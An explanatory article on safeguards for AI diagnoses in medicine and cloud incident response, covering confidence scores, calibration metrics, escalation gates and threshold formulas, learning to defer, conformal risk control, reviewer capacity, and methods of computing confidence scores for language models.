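# Human review of AI diagnoses in use: confidence scores, escalation to experts and continuous monitoring

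## What the safeguards are and where people fit in

In human review of AI diagnoses, qualified people check a computer program's *diagnosis*, its stated cause for an observed problem such as an illness, a faulty machine or a failing computer service. Many of the newer programs are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Engineers use them for *root cause analysis*, the search for the fault that set off an incident in a technical system. Doctors use them to list illnesses that would explain a patient's symptoms.

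Many mistakes in this work do little harm, such as when an engineer spends ten minutes on the wrong log file. A *critical conclusion* is a diagnosis that would do serious harm if it were wrong and someone acted on it, or right and everyone ignored it. Once a tool is in use, organisations have three main safeguards against that harm. They can attach a confidence score to each diagnosis, pass doubtful or dangerous ones to a human expert, and keep monitoring both the tool and the people who check it.

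### From alarm to repair

Few published tools include every step of a safeguarded diagnosis, so showing the whole process takes several of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, explains its diagnostic agent using the example of an online shop whose checkout page starts timing out at peak hours. An agent is an LLM that can call other software and choose what to look up next. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides an incident into four stages, which are detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. In the shop example, detection and triage are over, since an alarm has gone off and the on-call engineer has the case.

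The tool first gathers measurements of speed and load, program logs, and a list of recent changes. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a prototype with two sensible restrictions at this step. The prototype has read-only access, so it cannot alter the system it examines, and the software sends back any report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alarm.

Next the tool writes a diagnosis. The AWS agent starts with three candidates: a configuration change 20 minutes before the trouble, a slow payment provider, and a database connection pool near its limit (the pool is the fixed set of connections the service uses to reach its data). The configuration change affected only how much detail the logs record. The payment provider slowed down after the checkout did. The pool is at 94% of capacity, the timing fits and no evidence contradicts this explanation, so the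 agent names the pool as the root cause. An engineer would probably accept that diagnosis, but should notice how much it relies on timing. A slow database query could have filled the pool, which would make the full pool another symptom.

Next, the diagnosis gets a *confidence score*, a number or label for how likely it is to be correct. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match outcomes. In a well-calibrated tool, about 80% of the diagnoses scored 0.8 prove correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct diagnoses above wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that a tool can have good calibration without good discrimination. If a tool is right 80% of the time and gives every diagnosis a score of 0.8, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can use the scores to tell which diagnoses are more likely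 to be wrong.

The *gate* is the rule that lets diagnoses through if their confidence score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The share that goes through without human review is the *coverage*. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones at all, reduces the share of errors among the diagnoses that pass. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a root-cause tool that withholds low-confidence answers instead of sending them to a reviewer, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", and the company's engineers investigate without them.

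*Escalation* means handing a diagnosis to a human expert before anyone acts on it. That expert, the *reviewer*, accepts, changes or rejects it. Reviewers save little time if they have to start from nothing, so it matters what the handover contains. In AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the support engineer receives the investigation timeline, the affected resources, the measurements and logs, recent changes, the agent's recommended actions, and an assessment of scope and severity. No gate triggers this handover, so the on-call engineer has to choose "Ask for human support".

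At first, the AWS agent only wrote a plan for repairing the fault, and the operator carried it out. According to AWS, the current version can make the change itself, but only after it has displayed the exact operation, the target and the steps to undo it, and a person has approved. The agent then checks whether the problem has gone, and a log records what it did. The log is easy to neglect, but the other safeguards depend on it, because without recorded outcomes nobody can check whether a confidence score of 0.8 was justified.

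### From symptoms to treatment

A patient's diagnosis can follow a similar but slower process. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present g-AMIE, a Google system they built and tested with actors playing patients. It interviews the patient by text chat, while a second program checks each reply and removes individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly. Because a physician reviews every case, g-AMIE doesn't need a gate to decide which cases to escalate.

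AI Consult is closer to a gate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of it at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reverses the roles, so the clinician writes the diagnosis and an LLM checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician still decides and may *override* even a red warning, which means choosing not to follow the tool.

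The outcome is known last, often long after the treatment. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried a related system, AMIE, with patients of a Boston clinic. They took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit.

### Why an LLM's diagnosis is hard to check

Even after eight weeks, a chart records what other clinicians concluded, which is usually the best available standard but can still be wrong. In many cases, no one reaches a conclusion, because the patient recovers before anyone identifies the illness, or an engineer restarts a server and clears both the fault and the evidence of its cause.

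Free-text diagnoses are also harder to check than choices from a fixed list of faults, because they can be partly right. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases from cloud incidents, includes an LLM's answer that correctly names file upload as the affected function but then blames a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. An engineer in a hurry could accept the whole answer because the first half is correct. Software that grades answers by how much wording they share with the correct answer makes the same mistake.

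LLMs sometimes invent content, which specialists call hallucination. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *PACE-LM* that engineers cannot tell at first sight whether a model's root cause is right, because the predictions usually look correct. An LLM produces text piece by piece, with a probability for each piece given the ones before, but as Alves and Vermeersch explain, none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct. The same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, and how predictable the wording is has only a loose connection with whether the diagnosis is correct.

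Some causes lie beyond the tool's data. An engineer whom Senja and colleagues interviewed described a job that failed because the system could not fetch a software image, the packaged program it was meant to run. ARGUS reported that failure. But a clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted the image. ARGUS had no connection to that account, and its report did not indicate any further cause. A reviewer who checked every line of the report against the evidence would have found no error.

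### Doubt and severity

A diagnosis may need an expert because it could well be wrong, or because an error would be very harmful even if it is unlikely. A single score often does not distinguish between these two reasons, doubt and severity.

A severity rule has to account for what the patient might have if the diagnosis is wrong, as well as for the diagnosis itself. Suppose a tool diagnoses one patient with a particular throat virus at a score of 0.5, and the only plausible alternative is another virus that is also treated with rest. It diagnoses a second patient with tension headache at 0.95. If the scores are well calibrated, five in every hundred such headache diagnoses are wrong, and occasionally the real cause is bleeding in the brain. A rule that refers only diagnoses scored below 0.9 would send the first patient to a doctor and the second home. Sorting diagnoses by how alarming they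 sound would not help either, because "tension headache" sounds harmless.

Tools in use do mix probability and severity. At Penda, red marks cases with "high probability or severity of harm", so the colour alone does not distinguish a likely, moderate mistake from an unlikely, grave one. The clinician has to get that from the written reason that comes with the alert. ARGUS computes its confidence label from the share of data queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as past incidents, that contributed, so the label measures how complete the evidence was. A diagnosis can therefore be labelled "Very High" even when the real cause is in a system that ARGUS cannot access. Some engineers wanted the label to show whether the diagnosis was correct, and one worried that high confidence too early would send the team in the wrong direction.

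Severity is easier to handle through rules about actions. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a manual page for its Azure SRE Agent, recommends that a person approve each step during incidents in live systems and leaves the agent free to act in test systems. A speaker at @Scale (2026), an engineering conference, described an agent that at first only gives advice and later carries out low-risk, reversible actions under human oversight. Reversibility works fairly well as a test in computing, where engineers can often undo a change, but fewer actions in medicine can be undone.

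These rules protect a system only if someone sets them. Microsoft's agent asks for approval by default, but its incident response plans default to acting first and reporting later, even though Microsoft advises against this for live systems. The approval button also applies only to changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends emails and chat messages without approval.

### Where the person stands

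People often describe all of these arrangements as keeping a "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the phrase "widely endorsed but poorly defined". An AMIA diagram distinguishes between a human *in* the loop, who approves any action beforehand, a human *on* the loop, who supervises a system that acts independently, and a human *out* of the loop. For diagnoses, it helps to ask whether a person reviews the AI's output before every use, only when a case is flagged, or afterwards.

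Approval before every use takes the most time. An organisation can handle only as many cases as its reviewers can read, and in the meantime the patient waits or the service stays broken. g-AMIE eases this a little, since the physician can review the interview later instead of sitting through it. Approval before use looks the safest position, but the reviewer is its weak point. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and a long run of correct, well-written diagnoses is likely to encourage it. Duke Health's *Comment* gives four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor with thirty seconds per case lacks at least the time. Even a careful reviewer will miss a cause like the clean-up rule unless they look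 beyond the tool's own evidence.

A person who reviews only flagged diagnoses spends far less time than one who reviews them all, roughly in proportion to the number flagged. But no one sees the errors the AI makes with high confidence, because those aren't flagged. Lowering the threshold for flags catches more of these errors, but Korom and colleagues report that if it is too low, clinicians may begin to ignore alerts, which engineers and doctors call alert fatigue. Much also depends on who raises the flag. In the Boston clinic, a physician watched every chat live, with instructions to step in for danger to the patient or others, distress caused by the AI, possible clinical harm, or a request to stop. This can catch a confident error, but it takes a doctor's full attention for the whole conversation.

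Auditing afterwards is the cheapest of the three and delays no one, though it comes too late for the cases under review. In a *random audit*, experts review diagnoses chosen by chance, including those the gate let through, so they can find mistakes that nobody flagged. Penda's quality team audited an earlier version of AI Consult by drawing 100 cases at random and comparing the clinician's notes before and after the tool's advice. A sample of that size gives a fair picture of ordinary quality but can easily miss rare, dangerous mistakes. If a tool makes one such mistake in a thousand cases, 100 random cases have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing one. Audits also have to continue because of *drift*, a change in the cases, the data or the model that alters a tool's performance after launch.

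An organisation can move from one position to another as it gains experience. Utah is trying this with Doctronic's AI agent, which renews existing prescriptions, a simpler task than diagnosis. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before these reach a pharmacy, then review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. The pilot was still in the first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered its first five months.

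Microsoft suggests moving faster with its Azure agent, by watching its recommendations for two to four weeks and then no longer requiring approval for the kinds that people consistently approve. That seems reasonable for frequent, harmless tasks, but those approvals are weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with critical conclusions. A rare failure may not occur within a month, and people may approve consistently because they have stopped reading the recommendations.

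## Theory: when a doubtful diagnosis should go to a person

A gate with a threshold of 0.9 escalates every diagnosis that scores below 0.9. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on the quality of the scores, the harm a wrong diagnosis does, the reviewer's skill and the cost of the review. A formula short enough to work out by hand combines these factors, though some are hard to measure.

A hypothetical tool makes 1,000 diagnoses, 200 of them wrong. It gives 600 of the diagnoses a confidence score of 0.95, and 30 of those are wrong. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.575, and 170 of those are wrong. The gate passes the 600 and escalates the 400, so coverage is 60%.

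### What makes a score useful

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts past diagnoses into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that proved correct. The ECE is the average gap, with bigger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all diagnoses in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

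The invented tool has an ECE of zero because each confidence score equals the share of diagnoses with that score that are correct. Of the 600 diagnoses scored 0.95, 570 (95%) are correct, as are 230 (57.5%) of the 400 scored 0.575.

The *Brier score* is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. As Alves and Vermeersch explain, it splits into three parts:

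Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the calibration gap, squared before averaging, so a low value is good despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each bin's share correct and the tool's overall share correct. It is high when the scores separate diagnoses that are mostly right from diagnoses that are mostly wrong. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall accuracy *a* and equals *a* × (1 − *a*). For the invented tool, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.034 and uncertainty is 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.126.

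*ROC-AUC* measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get 0.5. The invented tool gets 0.78.

Scoring every diagnosis at the tool's overall accuracy, or *base rate*, of 0.8 would keep the ECE at zero, but resolution would also be zero, the Brier score would rise to 0.16, and ROC-AUC would drop to 0.5. A gate would then pass every diagnosis, including all 200 errors, if its threshold were 0.8 or less, and none if it were higher. A supplier who reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that a gate can use the scores to separate correct diagnoses from errors.

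Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. *Platt scaling*, a common method of recalibration, converts each score with an S-shaped curve that an analyst fits to past outcomes. Suppose the invented tool had scored its two groups at 0.99 and 0.90. Its ECE would be 0.154, and recalibration could bring that to zero by turning 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.575. But the curve always rises, so the diagnoses would stay in the same order. The top group would still contain its 30 errors, and ROC-AUC would still be 0.78. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) states that no strictly rising adjustment changes ROC-AUC. Improving the order requires more information about each case. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that only recalibration methods that also use the features of the case improved the order much.

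ROC-AUC is an imperfect guide to gates because it averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a strict gate depends only on the highest scores. Two tools with the same ROC-AUC can differ greatly in how many errors they make among their highest-scoring cases.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a diagnosis is correct, and *L* the loss if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects an error, and *c* the cost of a review, including any harm from the delay. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With review, it is *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the organisation pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Subtracting one from the other shows that review is worth its cost when

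(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Losses can be counted in reviews, so that *c* = 1. If the loss from an error equals 50 reviews and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 1 − 1/40, or 0.975. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the threshold drops to 0.933. If the reviewer catches 80% but the loss from an error equals only five reviews, the threshold is 0.75.

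The formula sends fewer cases to a worse reviewer because it treats the reviewer's skill as fixed and tests only whether reviewing a case is a good use of their time. It does not make the diagnoses between 0.933 and 0.975 any safer. When *L* is large and *d* is small, giving reviewers more time or better evidence will usually do more good than adjusting the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a simpler formula, 1 − *c*/*L*, which assumes that the human never errs. They prove that any consistent bias in the scores raises the expected cost. If every score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.975 passes diagnoses whose real chance of being correct is as low as 0.925. The formula at least makes the threshold explicit. In their tests, LLMs decided for themselves whether to escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini behaved as if its threshold were about 0.53, and the smaller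 GPT-5-nano as if it were 0.91. Neither size nor design predicted these differences among the eight models tested.

The loss *L* is set separately for each diagnosis, so the formula accounts for severity as well as doubt. The patient with a probable throat virus, scored at 0.5, has only one other plausible illness, which is also treated with rest. An error there would do almost no harm, so *d* × *L* is less than *c* and no score is low enough to justify a review. For the tension headache scored at 0.95, if one wrong diagnosis in 50 hides a bleed in the brain with a loss of 2,000 reviews, and the other 49 each have a loss of one review, the average loss is about 41 reviews. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.97, so the headache goes to a doctor. In practice, nobody knows the 2,000 or the one in 50 very well, and the answer depends heavily on both.

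*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The paper treats a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having a person review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. The two predictions therefore need different thresholds for review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to a person when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is above 33%.

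Reviewers can also do damage. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists correct output that a reviewer needlessly changes among the outcomes an organisation should record. Let *s* be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct diagnosis, and assume that a spoiled diagnosis costs the same *L* as any other error. Review is then worth its cost when

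(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

which is the same as *p* < (*d* − *c*/*L*) / (*d* + *s*).

Even a small *s* matters, because most diagnoses near a high threshold are correct, so the reviewer can spoil them. With *L* = 50 and *d* = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.918 if the reviewer spoils 5% of correct diagnoses. Among diagnoses with a 95% chance of being correct, this reviewer would remove four errors per hundred diagnoses and add almost five.

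Lonkar derives an equivalent rule more simply, by comparing the chance of error before review with the chance of error after it, plus *c*/*L*. Yu and colleagues leave out the cost and consider only accuracy, so review helps if the reviewer is more accurate than the model *on the cases that the gate escalates*. Their model was right on 92.7% of days without review, and they calculated that a reviewer would need to be right about 93% of the time to improve on that. In their simulation, a reviewer who was 90% accurate lowered the system's accuracy to 91.3%, and one who was 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%.

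### What review does to the 1,000 diagnoses

The invented tool's gate escalates 400 diagnoses, of which 170 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors leaves 34, which makes 64 in total with the 30 errors that passed the gate. A reviewer who catches 30% leaves 119, for a total of 149. The tool, scores and gate are the same in both cases, and either system could be described as having a human check every doubtful diagnosis. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often real reviewers catch errors. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the 30 errors that were never escalated. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the 230 correct diagnoses in the queue, either total grows by about 12.

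Each total in the table is the number of reviews plus the loss from the remaining errors, again measured in units of one review. The totals assume that the reviewer never changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

| Loss per error | Share of errors caught | Threshold | Total cost: no review | Total cost: review the 400 | Total cost: review all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 80% | 0.975 | 10,000 | 3,600 | **3,000** |
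| 50 | 30% | 0.933 | 10,000 | **7,850** | 8,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.75 | 1,000 | **720** | 1,200 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.333 | **1,000** | 1,145 | 1,700 |

The same gate sends too few diagnoses to review in the top row, where even those scored 0.95 should be reviewed, and wastes reviewers' time in the bottom row. The last column is probably too favourable because it is calculated as if a reviewer who reads 1,000 diagnoses catches the same share of errors as one who reads 400, even though the work takes longer and a smaller share of the cases contain errors.

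### Selective prediction

The formula needs values for *L*, *d* and *c*. Many researchers avoid them by using *selective prediction*, in which they set a target accuracy and measure how many cases a tool can handle at that level. The tool produces an answer and a score, and it abstains if the score is below a threshold. Moving the threshold traces a curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of cases the tool answers.

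Rabanser and Papernot compare this curve with the best that any ranking could achieve. With a perfect ranking, a tool that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without error. If it answered more, its accuracy would be 0.8 divided by the coverage. At 60% coverage the invented tool is 95% accurate, five points below the 100% that a perfect ranking would give.

They trace such gaps to five sources: evidence that does not settle the answer, a model too weak to use the evidence, poor ranking, too few test cases, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a patient's notes fit two illnesses equally well, a blood test might help, but a better scoring method will not. The blood test is unnecessary if the evidence was sufficient and the scores were in the wrong order.

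An organisation usually chooses the threshold by testing it on past cases with known outcomes, which assumes that future cases will resemble them. Even if they do, a threshold can do well on the past cases partly by chance and then be less accurate on new ones. In one of Alves and Vermeersch's tests, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on answers they had held back, so the error rate was nearly double the intended 3%.

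Selective prediction also treats an escalated case as resolved, whether or not the reviewer is more likely than the model to diagnose it correctly.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* also considers how well the reviewer would do. In its basic form, the system estimates how likely the model and the expert each are to be right about a case, and gives the case to whichever is more likely. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each call to the expert. The best rule is then to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least that penalty. This is a more flexible form of the earlier threshold, since the expert's skill can now vary from case to case. That matters for diagnosis because a gate based only on the tool's score would send the doctor cases with thin or contradictory evidence, which may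 be hard for the doctor too.

The original approach trains the model and the deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why with a toy problem in which a simple model cannot fit two groups of cases well. Training the model alone produces a compromise between the groups, but training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit one group well and leave the other to the expert. Few organisations can retrain a large language model for this purpose, so *post-hoc* methods, such as the one by Soen and colleagues, leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer.

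Modelling error risk separately does not always improve decisions. Yu and colleagues trained an estimator of error risk on six kinds of signal, such as disagreement between models and distance from familiar conditions. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its decisions led to greater losses, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416. Missing a warm day carried such a heavy penalty that the estimator had to recognise error risks of around 1%, and it had only 1,195 days to learn from, with errors on about a hundred of them. The same problem is likely with critical conclusions in general, because the cases that need the most exact probabilities also have the fewest past examples.

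Learning to defer needs records of the expert's decisions as well as the model's, and it usually assumes that the expert's skill is constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their method adjusts to such changes by tracking the expert's recent results. With chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tires over the week, it raised the combined system's average ROC-AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain.

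Their method also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. As the expert tires, the system gives more cases to the model, so human oversight is lowest at the end of a long shift. The system receives the expert's results only on deferred cases, so once it has almost stopped deferring, it gets little evidence of whether the expert has recovered.

### Conformal risk control

Neither approach promises anything about the error rate on new cases. *Conformal risk control* does, and the promise holds for a limited number of past cases instead of only in the long run. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from *n* past cases with known answers. For a gate, the loss on a case can be 1 if the diagnosis passes and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The organisation chooses a tolerable average loss, α, and then the lowest threshold at which

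(number of past cases that pass and are wrong + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

If no threshold satisfies this, every case goes to a person. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which the formula counts as an error. Suppose the 1,000 invented diagnoses are the past cases and α is 3%. The gate passes 30 errors, exactly 3% of the 1,000, but the formula allows only 29, so the threshold has to rise.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the past cases and the new one together, the new one would be equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1. Its expected loss is therefore the average over all *n* + 1 cases, and the formula keeps that average at or below α. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, although coverage is then low.

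A smaller tolerable loss requires more past cases. To limit unreviewed errors to one per thousand diagnoses, an organisation needs at least 999 past cases with known answers, and with only 999, the chosen threshold must let through no errors among them.

The guarantee is also easy to misread, because the 3% is a share of *all* diagnoses. Among the 600 that pass the gate, the error rate is 5%, and most people would care more about that number. The standard method cannot control it, because the method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, and the error rate among passing diagnoses can rise. If a stricter gate passed 300 diagnoses with 20 errors, the rate would go from 5% to 6.7%, even though fewer errors got through. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that each extra correct answer lowers the rate and each extra wrong one raises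 it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount for losses that can rise with the threshold.

Several later methods do cover the rate among accepted answers:

- *Learn-then-Test* treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, and accepts it only if the data make an excessive error rate unlikely. As *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes, this works whether or not the rate moves steadily with the threshold.
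- *LEC* (2025) argues that such tests are often too cautious, and instead controls the average of a simple sum built from two facts about each answer: whether the gate accepts it and whether it is wrong.
- Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow errors of different sizes, which suits diagnoses that differ in severity.
- *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the standard method comes close to its target if the past cases greatly outnumber the thresholds under consideration. Halving the possible excess takes about four times as many cases.

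All these guarantees concern groups of cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, specifies that the standard guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits came out above 10%, and a hospital gets only one split. An average can also hide frequent errors in a dangerous minority of cases. For example, a tool could be wrong about 1% of colds and 20% of heart attacks. Separate thresholds for the critical conclusions would address this, but each would need its own supply of past cases.

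### When the mix of cases changes

A change in case mix can be noticeable or go undetected. Suppose the hypothetical tool gets more difficult patients in winter, so it scores only 300 of 1,000 diagnoses at 0.95 and the other 700 at 0.575, and the scores are still accurate. The error rate among passing diagnoses stays at 5%, but the reviewers will certainly notice their queue growing from 400 to 700.

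Suppose instead that a new illness appears, which the tool mistakes for a familiar one. It still scores 600 diagnoses at 0.95, but only 80% of them are correct, so the gate passes 120 errors instead of 30. The queue and the scores look normal, and reviewers see none of these errors unless a random audit picks them up.

All three methods fail under the second kind of change. In selective prediction, the accuracy curve describes cases that no longer arrive. In learning to defer, the estimates for the model and the expert can both be wrong, because neither has a record with the new illness. In conformal risk control, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how much the average loss can then grow, but this limit adds up the differences between the new case and every past one. With 1,000 past cases, a difference of 0.001 from each makes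 the limit high enough to allow an error every time. The real loss might be far lower, but the theory no longer guarantees that.

Analysts can correct for some changes. If a clinic begins to see more elderly patients, but illness looks the same in each age group as before, analysts can keep the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases of elderly patients. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the theory to other data that are not exchangeable. It is harder to correct for a new virus, or for a software release that gives an old error message a new cause, because the link between evidence and diagnosis has changed and the past cases no longer contain the right answer.

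Yu and colleagues show that a gate can perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. They applied their Columbia River model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. The plain confidence rule escalated only 8% to 36% of days, so it missed many errors. A separate check measured how far each day's conditions were from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, so it detected the unfamiliar conditions but could not pick out the days on which the model was wrong. Escalating every day was still the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, provided the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time.

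For LLMs, the loss can also be in coverage. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best scoring method to new sets of questions and chose a new threshold to keep 95% accuracy, coverage dropped from 62.1% to 20.7%, so reviewers would have had to read about twice as many answers.

### The limit set by reviewers' hours

Every rule so far assumes that a reviewer is free when a case arrives. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that organisations often use LLMs at too large a scale for people to check everything. Even a gate can escalate more cases than the reviewers can read.

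*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models reviewers as a queue with a simple condition:

(cases per day × share escalated) / (number of reviewers × reviews each can do per day) < 1

If the hypothetical tool handles 1,000 cases a day and escalates 400, and each reviewer can read 50 a day, the clinic needs at least nine reviewers. Eight could read all 400 only if they were never idle. Because cases arrive unevenly, reviewers lose time in quiet hours that they can't make up later, and the backlog grows. In the difficult winter, when the tool escalates 700 cases a day, the clinic needs at least 15 reviewers.

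When there are too few reviewers to check every case, they should start with the cases where a review saves the most. Yu and colleagues prove that this policy has the lowest cost. The saving is (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *c*. With *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, reviewing a diagnosis with a 50% chance of being wrong and a loss of 5 saves as much as reviewing one with a 5% chance of being wrong and a loss of 50. A queue ordered from lowest to highest confidence would put the first far ahead of the second. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues for ranking cases by the chance of error, the impact, the cost, and whether a review can help. A reviewer who cannot see the system where the fault lies has a *d* near zero, so the case should go to someone who can.

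The cost *c* also rises with the queue, because time spent on one case delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to the cost of a review. If a backlog raises *c* from 1 to 4, the threshold for *L* = 50 and *d* = 0.8 falls from 0.975 to 0.90. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns such a policy while in use. The system receives human feedback late and only on the cases it defers, so it gets no direct evidence about the errors it lets through.

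*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* proposes a different remedy for a shortage of reviewers, raising the permitted error rate until the escalated cases fit the hours available. This keeps the queue under control, and the guarantee still formally holds at the looser rate. But the busiest days, such as those during a major outage or the peak of an epidemic, are often the dangerous ones, and the method would let the most errors through on those days. For critical conclusions, it would be safer to keep the error rate fixed and to add reviewers or give the tool fewer cases when the queue grows too long.

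## Benchmark comparisons of ways to compute a confidence score

Gates, deferral rules and conformal guarantees all use a confidence score, which developers can compute in several ways. Researchers usually compare these methods on short questions with known answers, because software can grade thousands of responses without an expert.

### How each kind of score is made

The simplest method is to prompt the model to give its diagnosis and then a number for how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. This works with any model and adds only a few words of output. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the number shifts with the wording of the request, though less in larger models.

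Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes for its *tokens*, the words or parts of words that it writes one at a time. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so the usual score is their geometric mean:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens. The arithmetic takes almost no computing time, but the company that runs the model has to release the probabilities, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that many companies do not.

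A *judge* is a separate LLM call that receives the question and the answer and grades the answer. It can use the model that produced the answer or a different one. Bouchard and Chauhan's judge must reply "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", which they convert to 1, 0 and 0.5. Other judges give a probability.

With *sampling*, the developer runs the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures how well the answers agree. Counting identical answers works for numbers, but it would treat "the connection pool is full" and "no database connections are free" as a disagreement. A small language model can therefore group the answers by meaning first, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

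entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × log(share of answers in the group)

Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of answers, and subtracting the result from 1. If the diagnosis is the connection pool in eight of ten runs and a slow query in the other two, the entropy is 0.50, the largest possible value is 2.30, and the score is 0.78. The score would be 1 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 0 if each had a different meaning.

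The remaining two methods learn from past answers that someone has graded. One uses the model's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. A small classifier, or *probe*, takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. This method requires access to the hidden state, which suppliers of closed models do not give.

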